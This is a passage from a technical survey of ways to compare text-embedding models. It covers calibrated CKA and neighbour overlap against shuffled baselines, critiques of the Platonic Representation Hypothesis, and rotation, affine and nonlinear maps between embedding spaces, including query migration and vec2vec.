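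The observed CKA of 0.5 is below the average for random labels, so it is not evidence of moderate agreement. The four documents can be assigned to B's four positions in 24 ways. Eight of these give the same opposite pairs as A and a CKA of 1, and the other 16 give 0.5, so the mean is 0.667 and no assignment scores lower than the observed one. Nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=2$ leads to the same conclusion. Each document keeps one of its two neighbours, for an overlap of 0.5, while chance would give 2/3.

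The problem persists with realistic numbers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated models grows with the ratio of vector width $d$ to the number of texts $n$. If the vectors vary equally in all directions, the expected score is about $d/(n+d)$. The nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of vector width.

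| Expected score of unrelated models | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, 1,024 dimensions | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| CKA, 4,096 dimensions | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which usually lowers the CKA baseline. One can measure it directly by keeping A's vectors in place, shuffling which text each of B's vectors belongs to, and computing the score again. Gröger and colleagues repeat this 200 times, pool the 200 shuffled scores with the observed one and take the value at the 95th percentile as a threshold $t$. They then rescale the observed score $s$:

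$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - t}{1 - t},\,0\right).$$

Calibration with a threshold of 0.51 lowers a raw CKA of 0.80 to 0.59. In simulations with unrelated vectors, raw scores rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

Searching for the best-matching layers inflates the score further. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. To correct for this, researchers can apply the same shuffle to all of B's layers, find the best-matching pair again, repeat this with new shuffles, and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima. Comparing only the final embeddings doesn't require this correction because there is just one pair.

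Shuffling assumes that the texts are interchangeable, but passages from the same document are not. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped texts. The ordinary shuffle is also too easy a baseline for retrieval models. Any two competent models place medical texts near other medical texts, so they will beat a baseline that pairs medical texts with legal ones. Shuffling only within each subject gives a harder baseline because it counts agreement about subjects as chance. A third model of similar quality is another useful reference, as it was for query-by-query success.

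It also helps to know the highest overlap one could reasonably expect. Even two training runs of the same model with different random seeds will rarely overlap 100%. If the two runs share 70% of their neighbours, an overlap of 65% between two different models is close to the maximum, but it would be far below the maximum if the runs shared 95%.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its revisions

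Chance similarity also affects the evidence for a broader claim about neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed that the representations of increasingly capable networks converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network processes pictures and another text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores, including CKA, rise with model size. But larger models usually have wider vectors and more layers, and both raise the scores even between unrelated models.

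Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, with 12 language models and 17 vision models. The widest vectors had eight times as many dimensions as there were pairs. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of items showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models place the same items near each other but not at the same distances. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

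*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on the numerical values of similarities. To separate the two changes, the paper adds a global measure that does not compare distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items by the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this measure also rose with model capability, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

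This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, since each can connect at most two items to their nearest neighbours. The two measures therefore overlap by construction, and some of their correlation would arise even if the models agreed only about neighbours.

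The second part of the study made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared link received the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by that model's 90th-percentile distance. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. For two lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau=0.01$.

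| Share of the original score that remains | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.6% | 39.2% | 5.8% |
| Spanning tree | 83.0% | 34.9% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues acknowledge that stricter weights necessarily lower the scores. Their main evidence is that the scores' increase with model capability also flattened. They found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and for 143 pairs of video and language models. Still, the percentages are compatible with many shared links differing in length by only about 10%. Such differences affect retrieval only where they change the order of the documents.

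Both studies compare language models with vision models and look at trends across model sizes. A flat trend in calibrated CKA doesn't mean that two particular text-embedding models lack a common global structure, because text models have far more in common than a language model and a vision model do, including much of their training data. But the two confounders also affect comparisons between text models, so a CKA computed on a few hundred texts can't be interpreted without its shuffled baseline.

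### Which measures to trust

A measure can pass the shuffling test and still miss the differences that matter. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 measures on networks that there was some independent reason to expect to be similar or different. Two of the six tests check whether a measure gives lower similarity to models whose accuracies or predictions differ more. Three others use groups of models trained differently, for example on correct or random labels, and check whether the measure rates models within a group as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether the measure rates layers that are further apart in a network as less similar.

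No measure did best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and 11th for networks that process graphs. The Jaccard version of nearest-neighbour overlap ranked first for vision but 12th for language. Even for language models the order depends on the test, as the results for BERT on film reviews show:

| Test (higher is better) | CKA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | Procrustes |
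|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Correlation with differences in predicted probabilities | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Separating models by how random their labels were | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Separating models by their reliance on planted shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Separating models by how much training text was altered | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
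| Correlation with distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The shortcut test is the closest to comparing retrieval models with equal scores. It trained groups of models on texts containing an artificial clue to the label. The clue was more reliable for some groups than for others, so the groups came to depend on different features. Neighbour overlap detected this difference better than CKA did. The first row also fits what we expected from the theory. The ten BERT models differed only in their random seed, and neither measure usefully indicated which of them were equally accurate.

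All the models in these tests are classifiers, so the ranking may not carry over to retrieval, where closeness between individual texts directly determines the output. This is a reason to report neighbour overlap alongside CKA, even though neighbour overlap ranks lower for language.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, took a different approach with 35 vision models. They asked how well a measure separates pairs of models from the same family from pairs of different families, where a family combines a type of architecture with a type of training. Their statistic $d'$ is the gap between the two groups' mean similarities, in standard deviations. The more freely a measure lets one model's vectors be adjusted to fit the other's, the worse it separated the families:

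| Measure | What it permits | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | pairing up coordinates, with weights | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation and reflection | 3.18 |
| Linear prediction | any linear map | 2.33 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which fits no map, scored highest at 3.95. It is the rank correlation between two tables of pairwise dissimilarities, so it is closely related to CKA, which Wu and colleagues did not test. A measure can separate model families without detecting what the models know. One that recorded only the width of the vectors might do fairly well, since related models often have similar widths. Still, the order of the three fitted measures suggests that a good linear fit between two models with tied scores is less distinctive than a good rotation.

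### Tied models built from related language models

The closest published case to a tied pair with a full internal comparison comes from Chan and colleagues, who tested whether language models that reason better also make better embedding models. They used five pairs, each made up of a language model and a version of it with further training. In four pairs, the further training was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for verifiably correct answers to problems such as mathematics questions. In the fifth, it was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples. They turned all ten models into embedding models with the same recipe and the same 1.6 million training examples, and averaged the scores over three training runs.

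| Starting model and further training | Multilingual MTEB | MTEB code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement | 54.73 / 54.54 | 58.98 / 58.72 | 17.71 / 17.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, reinforcement | 51.25 / 51.27 | 57.41 / 57.53 | 14.05 / 13.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, reinforcement | 46.19 / 46.25 | 45.47 / 45.87 | 9.02 / 9.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 59.85 / 59.79 | 63.90 / 64.57 | 18.10 / 18.17 |
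| Qwen3-0.6B, supervised | 53.50 / 41.47 | 55.29 / 56.28 | 13.06 / 13.71 |

The scores within each reinforcement pair are tied to within one point, and the largest of the 12 gaps is 0.67. Chan and colleagues call these scores statistically identical, which is too strong because some gaps are many times larger than their variation between training runs. On code, the Qwen3-4B pair differs by 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.03. That standard deviation reflects only differences between training runs, and a confidence interval over queries would be wider. The supervised pair is within a point on code and on BRIGHT but 12 points apart on multilingual MTEB, so a researcher who ran only the first two benchmarks would have called it a tie too.

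The detailed comparison concerns the DeepSeek pair from the first section. The researchers show its high CKA as a colour map of layer pairs, without a shuffled baseline, so the exact size is hard to interpret. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a supervised pair had clearly lower CKA on the same texts, even though wide vectors should inflate its CKA about as much.

The neighbour overlaps, which are Jaccard similarities averaged over layers, were:

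| | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement pair, language models | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| Reinforcement pair, embedding models | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |
| Supervised pair, language models | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Supervised pair, embedding models | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.474 means that the two embedding models share at most 64% of their ten nearest neighbours on average, despite their common origin and identical embedding training. The overlap also fell slightly during embedding training, while the other measures rose, mostly within the first 200 of about 780 steps. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reorganizes local neighbourhoods irreversibly. This goes beyond the evidence, because they list no pair of embedding models built from the same language model with different seeds. If such a pair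 also shared only 64% of their neighbours, reinforcement learning would not explain the low overlap.

The choice of texts may also lower the overlap. The main comparison used individual tokens from only 32 worked solutions to hard competition problems, all of which had passed a correctness check. The reinforcement training was also on mathematics, so one would expect the two models to differ most on these texts. Ordinary documents could give a higher overlap.

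The researchers' measure of coordinate agreement does depend strongly on the texts. They fitted a Procrustes map $O$ between the two models and examined how widely each of its rows spreads over the columns. The squares of the entries in a row add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities:

$$H_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1 + \frac{1}{D\log D}\sum_{i,j} O_{ij}^2\log O_{ij}^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The score is 1 if every coordinate of one model corresponds to a single coordinate of the other, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all of them.

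| $H_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | Mathematics solutions | MMLU-Pro (questions from many fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised pair, language models | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| Supervised pair, embedding models | 0.143 | 0.711 |
| Reinforcement pair, language models | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Reinforcement pair, embedding models | 0.864 | 0.981 |

With 1,536 dimensions, a score of 0.864 is roughly what would result from spreading each coordinate over three others, and a score of 0.161 corresponds to spreading it over about 470. Chan and colleagues describe the rotation between the two reinforcement-pair language models as nearly a one-to-one matching. That description fits the pair's result on MMLU-Pro but not its result on mathematics, which is close to the supervised pair's.

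They also argue that embedding training realigns models whose coordinates have drifted apart. On the mathematics texts, this happened only for the DeepSeek pair, where the drift was large. For the other three reinforcement pairs, the score fell during embedding training. It fell most for Qwen3-4B, from 0.812 to 0.586, although the two Qwen3-4B embedding models still tie on the benchmark.

The supervised pair's low neighbour overlap and the 12-point gap in the score table come from different pairs of models, so the overlap can't be used to explain the gap. The internal analysis compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, while the score table compares Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Qwen3-0.6B. The only published internal measure for the second pair's embedding models is $H_{\mathrm{inv}}$, which is 0.492 on mathematics. This isn't far below the 0.586 of the tied Qwen3-4B pair, so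 agreement between coordinates did not clearly distinguish the pair with a large score gap from a pair without one.

The news-topic probe from the first section worked on both models in the DeepSeek pair, probably because they have a common ancestor, so models with tied scores from different companies would almost certainly fail the same test. But a common ancestor doesn't guarantee agreement, since the models in the supervised pair also have one and share very few neighbours.

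### Does geometry predict the score?

If the shape of an embedding space determined how well a model retrieves, equal scores would at least suggest similar shapes. One aspect of shape does track performance closely. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, took texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and measured how far the ten nearest neighbours of the one overlap with those of the other within a single model. Across 25 embedding models, they computed the rank correlation between this consistency and the benchmark score:

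| Task | Rank correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Matching translations (Tatoeba, ten languages) | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Finding answers to science questions (ARCChallenge) | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Finding answers in FAQ pages (WebFAQ, 13 languages) | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Matching documents and summaries (SummEval) | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| Recognizing contradictions (RTE3, four languages) | −0.23 to 0.49 |

The correlations are strong partly because the measure overlaps with the retrieval score. If a question and its answer have the same neighbours, they usually lie close together, and that closeness raises the retrieval score. The models also ranged from 35 to 71 on multilingual MTEB, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about models within a point of each other. Most importantly for tied models, the measure never compares one model with another, so it can't show whether they arrange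 the subjects alike.

A description of the whole space has the same limitation. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the embeddings of 27 models on 11 retrieval datasets with a set of numbers that describe properties such as clustering, the spread of distances and the number of dimensions effectively used. A statistical model used these sets of numbers, or signatures, to predict recall in the top 20 on unseen datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The best single number, effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings use, reached 0.47. Signatures were more similar within model families than between them, and family mattered more than size. Guessing from the signature which of the 27 models had produced a set of embeddings was correct 66% of the time, against 4% for always guessing the most common model.

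Different signatures are therefore good evidence that two tied models have spaces of different shape. Equal signatures are much weaker evidence that the models agree, because a signature doesn't depend on which text is at which point. In the four-document example, both models place four points evenly on a circle, so every signature is the same for both.

In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) modified one retrieval model, E5-base-v2, in several ways and measured how much its geometry and scores changed. Some versions received further contrastive training. Others were trained to fill in masked words, which is not a retrieval task, and one had random noise added to its weights. The last two columns show the change in nDCG@10, in points.

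| Change to E5-base-v2 | Share of ten neighbours kept | CKA with the original | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, small set of added weights | 0.60 | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.57 | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise | 0.57 | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO | 0.43 | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

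Tonmoy presents contrastive and masked-word training as changing the geometry equally but with very different effects. The changes are only loosely matched, because the masked-word versions kept fewer neighbours and had lower CKA, and the versions that moved furthest also lost the most. The second and third rows are better matched, since both kept 57% of their neighbours, but noise lowered the NFCorpus score four times as much as contrastive training did. The choice of texts may explain some of this, because Tonmoy measured the geometry only on queries, so neither measure could show whether the queries had moved relative to the documents.

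The contrastive rows help interpret other neighbour overlaps. After modest further training for the same kind of task, four of a model's ten nearest neighbours changed, but it lost only one or two points. The two DeepSeek models differ by about as much, although the two figures come from different kinds of text.

For BERT, which had been trained to fill in masked words and started as a poor retriever, more change went with more improvement rather than more damage. Further masked-word training left 84% of its neighbours in place and raised its NFCorpus score by 1.2 points, while contrastive training left only 32% in place and raised the score by 16 points. The amount of geometric change therefore doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse.

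## Fitting a linear map from one model to the other

CKA and neighbour overlap measure how alike two spaces are, but they don't convert vectors from one space into the other. A fitted linear map does, which allows a more direct test. A query encoded by model A can be converted with the map and used to search documents encoded by model B. If the models differ only by the map, this search returns the same documents as a search with B's own encoding of the query.

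### How to fit and score a map

1. Encode the same texts with both models. Include queries as well as documents, each with its usual prompt. Ten to twenty thousand texts are enough for most models.
2. Set test texts aside in two ways, once at random and once by topic, so that one of the tests covers subjects the map has never seen.
3. Subtract each model's mean training vector from its embeddings.
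4. Fit a rotation, an affine map and a small nonlinear map from A to B, and then from B to A.
5. Score every map on the test texts, by reconstruction and by retrieval.
6. Shuffle the training pairs and repeat the fit for a null baseline.

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred training vectors of A and B, one text per row. The best rotation, the Procrustes map, comes from the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$, which splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the map:

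$$X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad M = UV^\top.$$

If the models differ in width, one can pad the narrower vectors with zeros, which doesn't change their dot products. The affine map is a ridge regression,

$$M = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large entries and a separate set of validation texts determines its value. For the nonlinear map, a network with one hidden layer can add a correction to the affine map's output. Any improvement on new texts then comes from the correction.

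Reconstruction measures how close the converted vectors $\hat y_i$ are to B's real vectors $y_i$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|y_i-\hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}.$$

A map that outputs B's mean vector $\bar y$ for every text scores 0. For retrieval, *ERA* (2026), which trains a nonlinear map for this purpose, states the aim as

$$g(f_A(q))\cdot f_B(d) \approx f_B(q)\cdot f_B(d),$$

where $g$ is the map and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two encoders. B's mean has to go back onto the converted query before the search, because the stored documents still contain it. The resulting recall then falls somewhere between that of a map fitted on shuffled pairs and that of B's own queries.

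### What each kind of map implies

If a rotation brings the recall of mapped queries close to that of B's own queries, the two models' embeddings have largely the same distances and angles. They differ mainly in their axes, which the training loss does not determine.

If an affine map works but a rotation doesn't, both models encode the same distinctions between texts but weight them differently. For example, one model might separate texts strongly by date and the other only slightly. A rotation can also fail merely because the embeddings differ in scale or by a constant offset, so these causes should be ruled out first. Fitting queries and documents separately also helps, since two models with equal scores can stretch them in opposite ways.

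If a nonlinear map works but a linear one doesn't, both models contain the information, but weighted sums of one model's coordinates can't reproduce the other's. This is weak evidence of shared structure, because a flexible enough network can map between almost any two models that tell texts apart, including the two in the four-document example. A nonlinear map is informative mainly if it is small and works on topics outside its training data.

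A map that fits the training vectors more closely doesn't always retrieve better. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) compared rotations with unrestricted matrices for pairs drawn from seven text-embedding models. An unrestricted matrix fitted by least squares matches the training vectors at least as closely as a rotation, because rotations are among the possible solutions. Yet the rotation usually retrieved better, especially when the queries came from the stronger model. Least squares shrinks whatever it can't predict, which may include distinctions that only the stronger model makes. When the queries came from the weaker model, the unrestricted matrix sometimes did better.

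### How good a rotation to expect

Under a shared encoder, exactly equal scores leave only a rotation or reflection between two models. Maystre and colleagues prove a version for nearly equal scores. Let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square difference between the two models' dot products over all pairs of texts, and $D$ the number of dimensions. After the best rotation,

$$\text{mean squared distance between matching vectors} \;\le\; \sqrt{2D}\,\delta.$$

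The bound needs no centring and doesn't depend on the number of texts. It is tight, because some sets of vectors reach it exactly. For vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, it guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.95 only if $\delta$ is at most 0.0022. Two unrelated models whose vectors spread evenly over all directions have a $\delta$ of about 0.044. The bound is then 2, which has no practical value because it is the typical squared distance between unrelated vectors. The measured distances were well below the bound for all 21 pairs of the seven models.

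Maystre and colleagues then used every model's queries to search every model's documents, in 49 combinations on each of three datasets. They fitted each rotation on 10,000 random documents from the collection. Retrieval across models failed almost completely without a rotation but worked with one. On two of the three datasets, a stronger model's queries could retrieve considerably better from a weak model's index than the weak model's own queries did. Fitting on more than about 10,000 texts brought little further gain.

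This is good evidence that separately developed retrieval models share much of their geometry. But the collections had at most about 226,000 documents. The fit also used documents from the same collection as the test, so the result doesn't show that the same rotation would work on another subject.

### Errors that make a fit look too good

With fewer training texts than dimensions, an unrestricted matrix can usually convert the training vectors exactly, even if the pairs are shuffled. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries on 128 texts. The training fit is then meaningless, but held-out texts can still be informative. For maps between five language models, the nearest neighbour of a converted vector was the right text 70% to 97% of the time, against 3% by chance. With only 32 candidates, though, a map that preserved little more than the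 subject of each text could have done well.

This error can also occur with rotations. When there are only a few texts and the space has many dimensions, the text vectors are often almost at right angles to one another. Their dot products are then similar in any two models, so a rotation can line up the training vectors whether or not the pairs are correct.

A shared mean direction inflates cosine similarity. Suppose all of B's vectors have length 1 and have a common component of length 0.9. A "map" that outputs this component for every text has an average cosine of 0.9 with the correct vectors, but it can't tell any two texts apart. Something similar happened in experiments by Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They compared vec2vec, a network that translates embeddings without any text encoded by both models, with a standard matching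 method called optimal transport. For translation from GTR to E5, the two had the same average cosine:

| GTR to E5, 8,192 candidates | Average cosine | Right text ranked first | Average rank of right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0% | 3,888 |

A random order would give an average rank of about 4,096, so the second method had found almost nothing.

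Testing a map only on the topics it was trained on can't show whether it fails on others. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages from Wikipedia. When they tested the GTR–E5 translator on medical records, it ranked the right text first only 1% of the time, although the average cosine was still 0.82. Translation from GTE to Stella, two models built on BERT, still ranked the right text first every time. The new topic may not be the only cause of the drop for GTR and E5. Medical records probably resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so the same error in a vector is more likely to put a wrong text first. Fitting a second map on medical records would separate the two causes. If that map succeeds, the models share structure on this topic, but a different map describes it.

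### Maps that work in only one direction

Suppose model A encodes the subject and date of a text and model B only the subject. A linear map can then convert A's vectors into B's by discarding the date, but no map can recover the date from B. Someone who fitted only the map from A to B would wrongly conclude that the two models contain the same information.

Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, turn this asymmetry into a theory. Their measure of how well encoder $g$ converts into encoder $h$ is

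$$d(h,g) = \inf_{\psi}\,\sup_{t}\,\|h(t)-\psi(g(t))\|,$$

the error on the worst text $t$ under the best invertible affine map $\psi$. The rank of an encoder is the number of dimensions that its vectors span. If $d(h,g)$ is zero, the rank of $h$ can't exceed that of $g$. If the ranks are also equal, an invertible affine map connects the encoders and the conversion works both ways. (The measure can be zero even when the map has to discard a direction, because an invertible map can shrink that direction as far as one likes.)

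The theory also covers classifiers that apply a softmax to an affine function of the vectors. For any such classifier on $h$, there is one on $g$ whose predicted probabilities differ from the original's by at most a constant times the size of the classifier's weights times $d(h,g)$. This bound justifies carrying a probe through a map, but only in the direction in which the map works.

Exact ranks are of limited use because a trained encoder's embeddings usually vary at least slightly along every direction in their space. Comparing the $R^2$ of the maps from each model to the other is more informative. For a rotation between models of equal width, the total squared error is the same both ways, because undoing a rotation doesn't change any lengths.

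Retrieval can still be better in one direction than in the other. When Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from the text model Granite into the space of the image–caption model CLIP, the right text ranked first 35% of the time, compared with 72% in the opposite direction. Passages may simply lie closer together in CLIP's space, where a small error is enough to bring up the wrong one, so the difference doesn't show that CLIP contains more information.

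### Can mapped queries replace the old model's?

A company that switches to a new retrieval model normally has to encode every document again. With a map between the two models, the new model's queries could search the old index instead. Two studies of this idea reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, mapped queries from a new model, MPNet, into an index of a million texts encoded by an old one, MiniLM. With maps fitted on 20,000 texts, rotations recovered 95% to 97% of the new model's Recall@10, and small networks recovered 98% to 99%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that mapped queries should instead be compared with the old model, which takes no extra work to keep. They tested five kinds of map on 15 pairs of models, mostly on a million web passages. Mapped queries beat the old model for only one pair, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B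 and its 8B version, and by at most 0.0044, which is below the margin of 0.005 they had set in advance.

Both results can be true because the studies use different baselines. Suppose the old model finds 88% of the relevant documents and the new one finds 90%. Mapped queries that keep 95% of the new model's recall find 85.5%, which is worse than not upgrading. On the 12 pairs in the main comparison where the new model was a real improvement, mapped queries needed to keep between 91.9% and 99.2% of the new model's recall to match the old model.

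The yardstick doesn't fully explain the difference, however. In the migration study, queries mapped by a rotation kept a median of only 60% of the new model's recall. One reason may be that Vejendla's queries were documents from the same datasets as the training texts, while most queries in the migration study were web searches. A lack of queries in the training data can't be the whole reason, because Zhao and colleagues also fitted maps on queries.

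Vejendla's numbers are also hard to reconcile with other findings. Vejendla counted as correct the ten texts that the new model would return. But a perfect map turns the new model's query vector into the old model's, and so returns the old model's results. A recovery of 99% therefore suggests that the two models already had nearly identical top tens, whereas most pairs in the comparison by Caspari and colleagues shared six results or fewer. In another test, the old vectors were averages of GloVe word vectors, which Vejendla had passed through a random matrix. There is no reason to expect MPNet's query vectors to align with the resulting axes, yet without any map they recovered 21% of the correct neighbours among a million texts, compared with about 0.001% by chance. Until someone replicates these results, the migration study is the safer guide.

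The old model's recall is also the right reference for shared structure, though for a different reason. If a map converted the new model's queries perfectly, they would score exactly as well as the old model's own queries. Any shortfall therefore measures what the map fails to carry across. Three pairs with nearly equal scores differ greatly by this measure:

| Index / queries | Recall@10 of each model alone | Queries mapped by rotation | Best map | Reconstruction by rotation |
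|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base / e5-base | 0.881 / 0.880 | 0.763 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| CodeSage small / CodeSage base | 0.989 / 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| bge-m3 / bge-small | 0.859 / 0.865 | 0.456 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The first two pairs are within the margin of 0.005 and the third is just outside it. For bge-m3 and bge-small, the best map loses almost half of the recall, even though the old model's top 50 contains 76% of the new model's top ten. These two models agree on results much more than any of the tested maps can reproduce. Width may be part of the reason, since a linear map from bge-small's 384 dimensions can't fill all of bge-m3's 1,024. But queries from bge-m3 did no better when mapped into MiniLM's 384-dimensional index. Zhao and colleagues fitted each pair in only one direction, so their results can't show whether width contributes to the loss.

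The last column is 1 minus the size of the error relative to the size of the vectors. The CodeSage pair has the worst reconstruction of the three and the best retrieval. Its index holds 45,773 pieces of code, compared with a million passages for the other two pairs, so a rough conversion is often enough to find the right one. Within the web passages, reconstruction correlated with retrieval at 0.76 over ten pairs, and CKA did equally well. Neither measure was a useful guide to retrieval when Zhao and colleagues compared pairs across collections.

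The type of map mattered too. Rotations worked best for the three pairs within the bge family, and ridge affine maps worked best for six of the other seven pairs on web passages. The difference was largest for e5-base queries in a MiniLM index, where a rotation kept 6% of the new model's recall and an affine map kept 64%. This may be because E5's vectors appear to share a large mean component, as the GTR example suggests, and a rotation can't add a constant to correct for it.

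Limiting the map's rank reduced recall more than requiring the map to be affine. For bge-base and e5-base, an affine map of rank 64 kept 44% of the new model's recall, one of rank 128 kept 82%, and a full-rank one kept 95%. The two models therefore agree on more than a few broad distinctions, which a high CKA alone couldn't have shown. A small network initialized from the affine map scored within 0.025 of it on every pair. In *Drift-Adapter*, networks beat the affine maps by about one to two points, but those maps had a rank of only 64, so some of the gain could come from the networks' additional directions.

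Maystre and colleagues had more success with mapped queries than Zhao and colleagues did, probably in part because Maystre's models included older ones, such as LaBSE from 2020, whose weaker indexes are easier to improve on.

### Two training runs of the same model

Comparing two runs of the same training recipe shows how well a map can work in a favourable case. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used sparse autoencoders to compare nine runs of the small language model Pythia-70m with different random starting points. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Its encoder detects which features are active in a vector, and its decoder adds up their directions.

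An autoencoder trained on one run failed on the others, and from the middle layers on, its reconstructions were worse than always outputting the mean vector. With a single rotation fitted on one batch of text, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random by the tests McCann applied, so the runs had no preferred axes in common.

This result is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a toy model that McCann also studied, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore show only that the two clouds of vectors have the same overall shape. A stricter test is whether the same features become active on the same words. In Pythia, the rotation raised the correlation between a feature's activity in two runs from almost zero to between 0.25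 and 0.44, but many features still didn't match.

Another of McCann's findings conflicts with the idea of a random rotation. Even with no rotation applied to align the runs, almost every decoder direction in one run's autoencoder had a close match in another's, with an average cosine above 0.9 at most layers. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave even the best matches below about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and retained much of them, which would make the match an artefact.

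*Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's shorter account, proposes a test on models with more than ten billion parameters, in which the rotation hypothesis would fail if a rotation did not improve reconstruction. This test is easy to pass because reconstruction without a rotation is usually poor. Comparing feature activity with that of shuffled pairs would be a stricter test. A similar experiment on two runs of one retrieval model would also give a realistic upper limit on how well maps between different models can fit.

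### Finding a map without paired texts

If two clouds of vectors have the same distinctive shape, it should be possible to line them up without knowing which points belong together. This is the idea behind vec2vec. Jha and colleagues took a million passages encoded by one model and a different million encoded by another. Small networks convert both sets into a common space and from there into either model's space. Training combines four demands:

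- A second network, trained to tell converted vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other model and back should also return unchanged.
- Converted vectors should keep the same dot products with one another as the originals.

With vec2vec, the right text ranked first among 8,192 candidates for 82% to 100% of new Wikipedia passages in each of the 20 directed pairs of five models. The training data contained no paired examples, so wrong pairings can't explain the result, and it is strong evidence that the models arrange such passages in similar ways. It doesn't show that a linear map would be enough, because vec2vec is nonlinear and the comparison included no linear map fitted on pairs.

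Some of the 20 results are less impressive than they look. For GTE, Stella and E5, the right text ranked first at least 99% of the time without any translation. These three models already share axes, presumably because they all build on BERT. Only the pairs that involve GTR, which builds on T5, or Granite, which builds on RoBERTa, really test the translation, because their untranslated vectors performed no better than chance.

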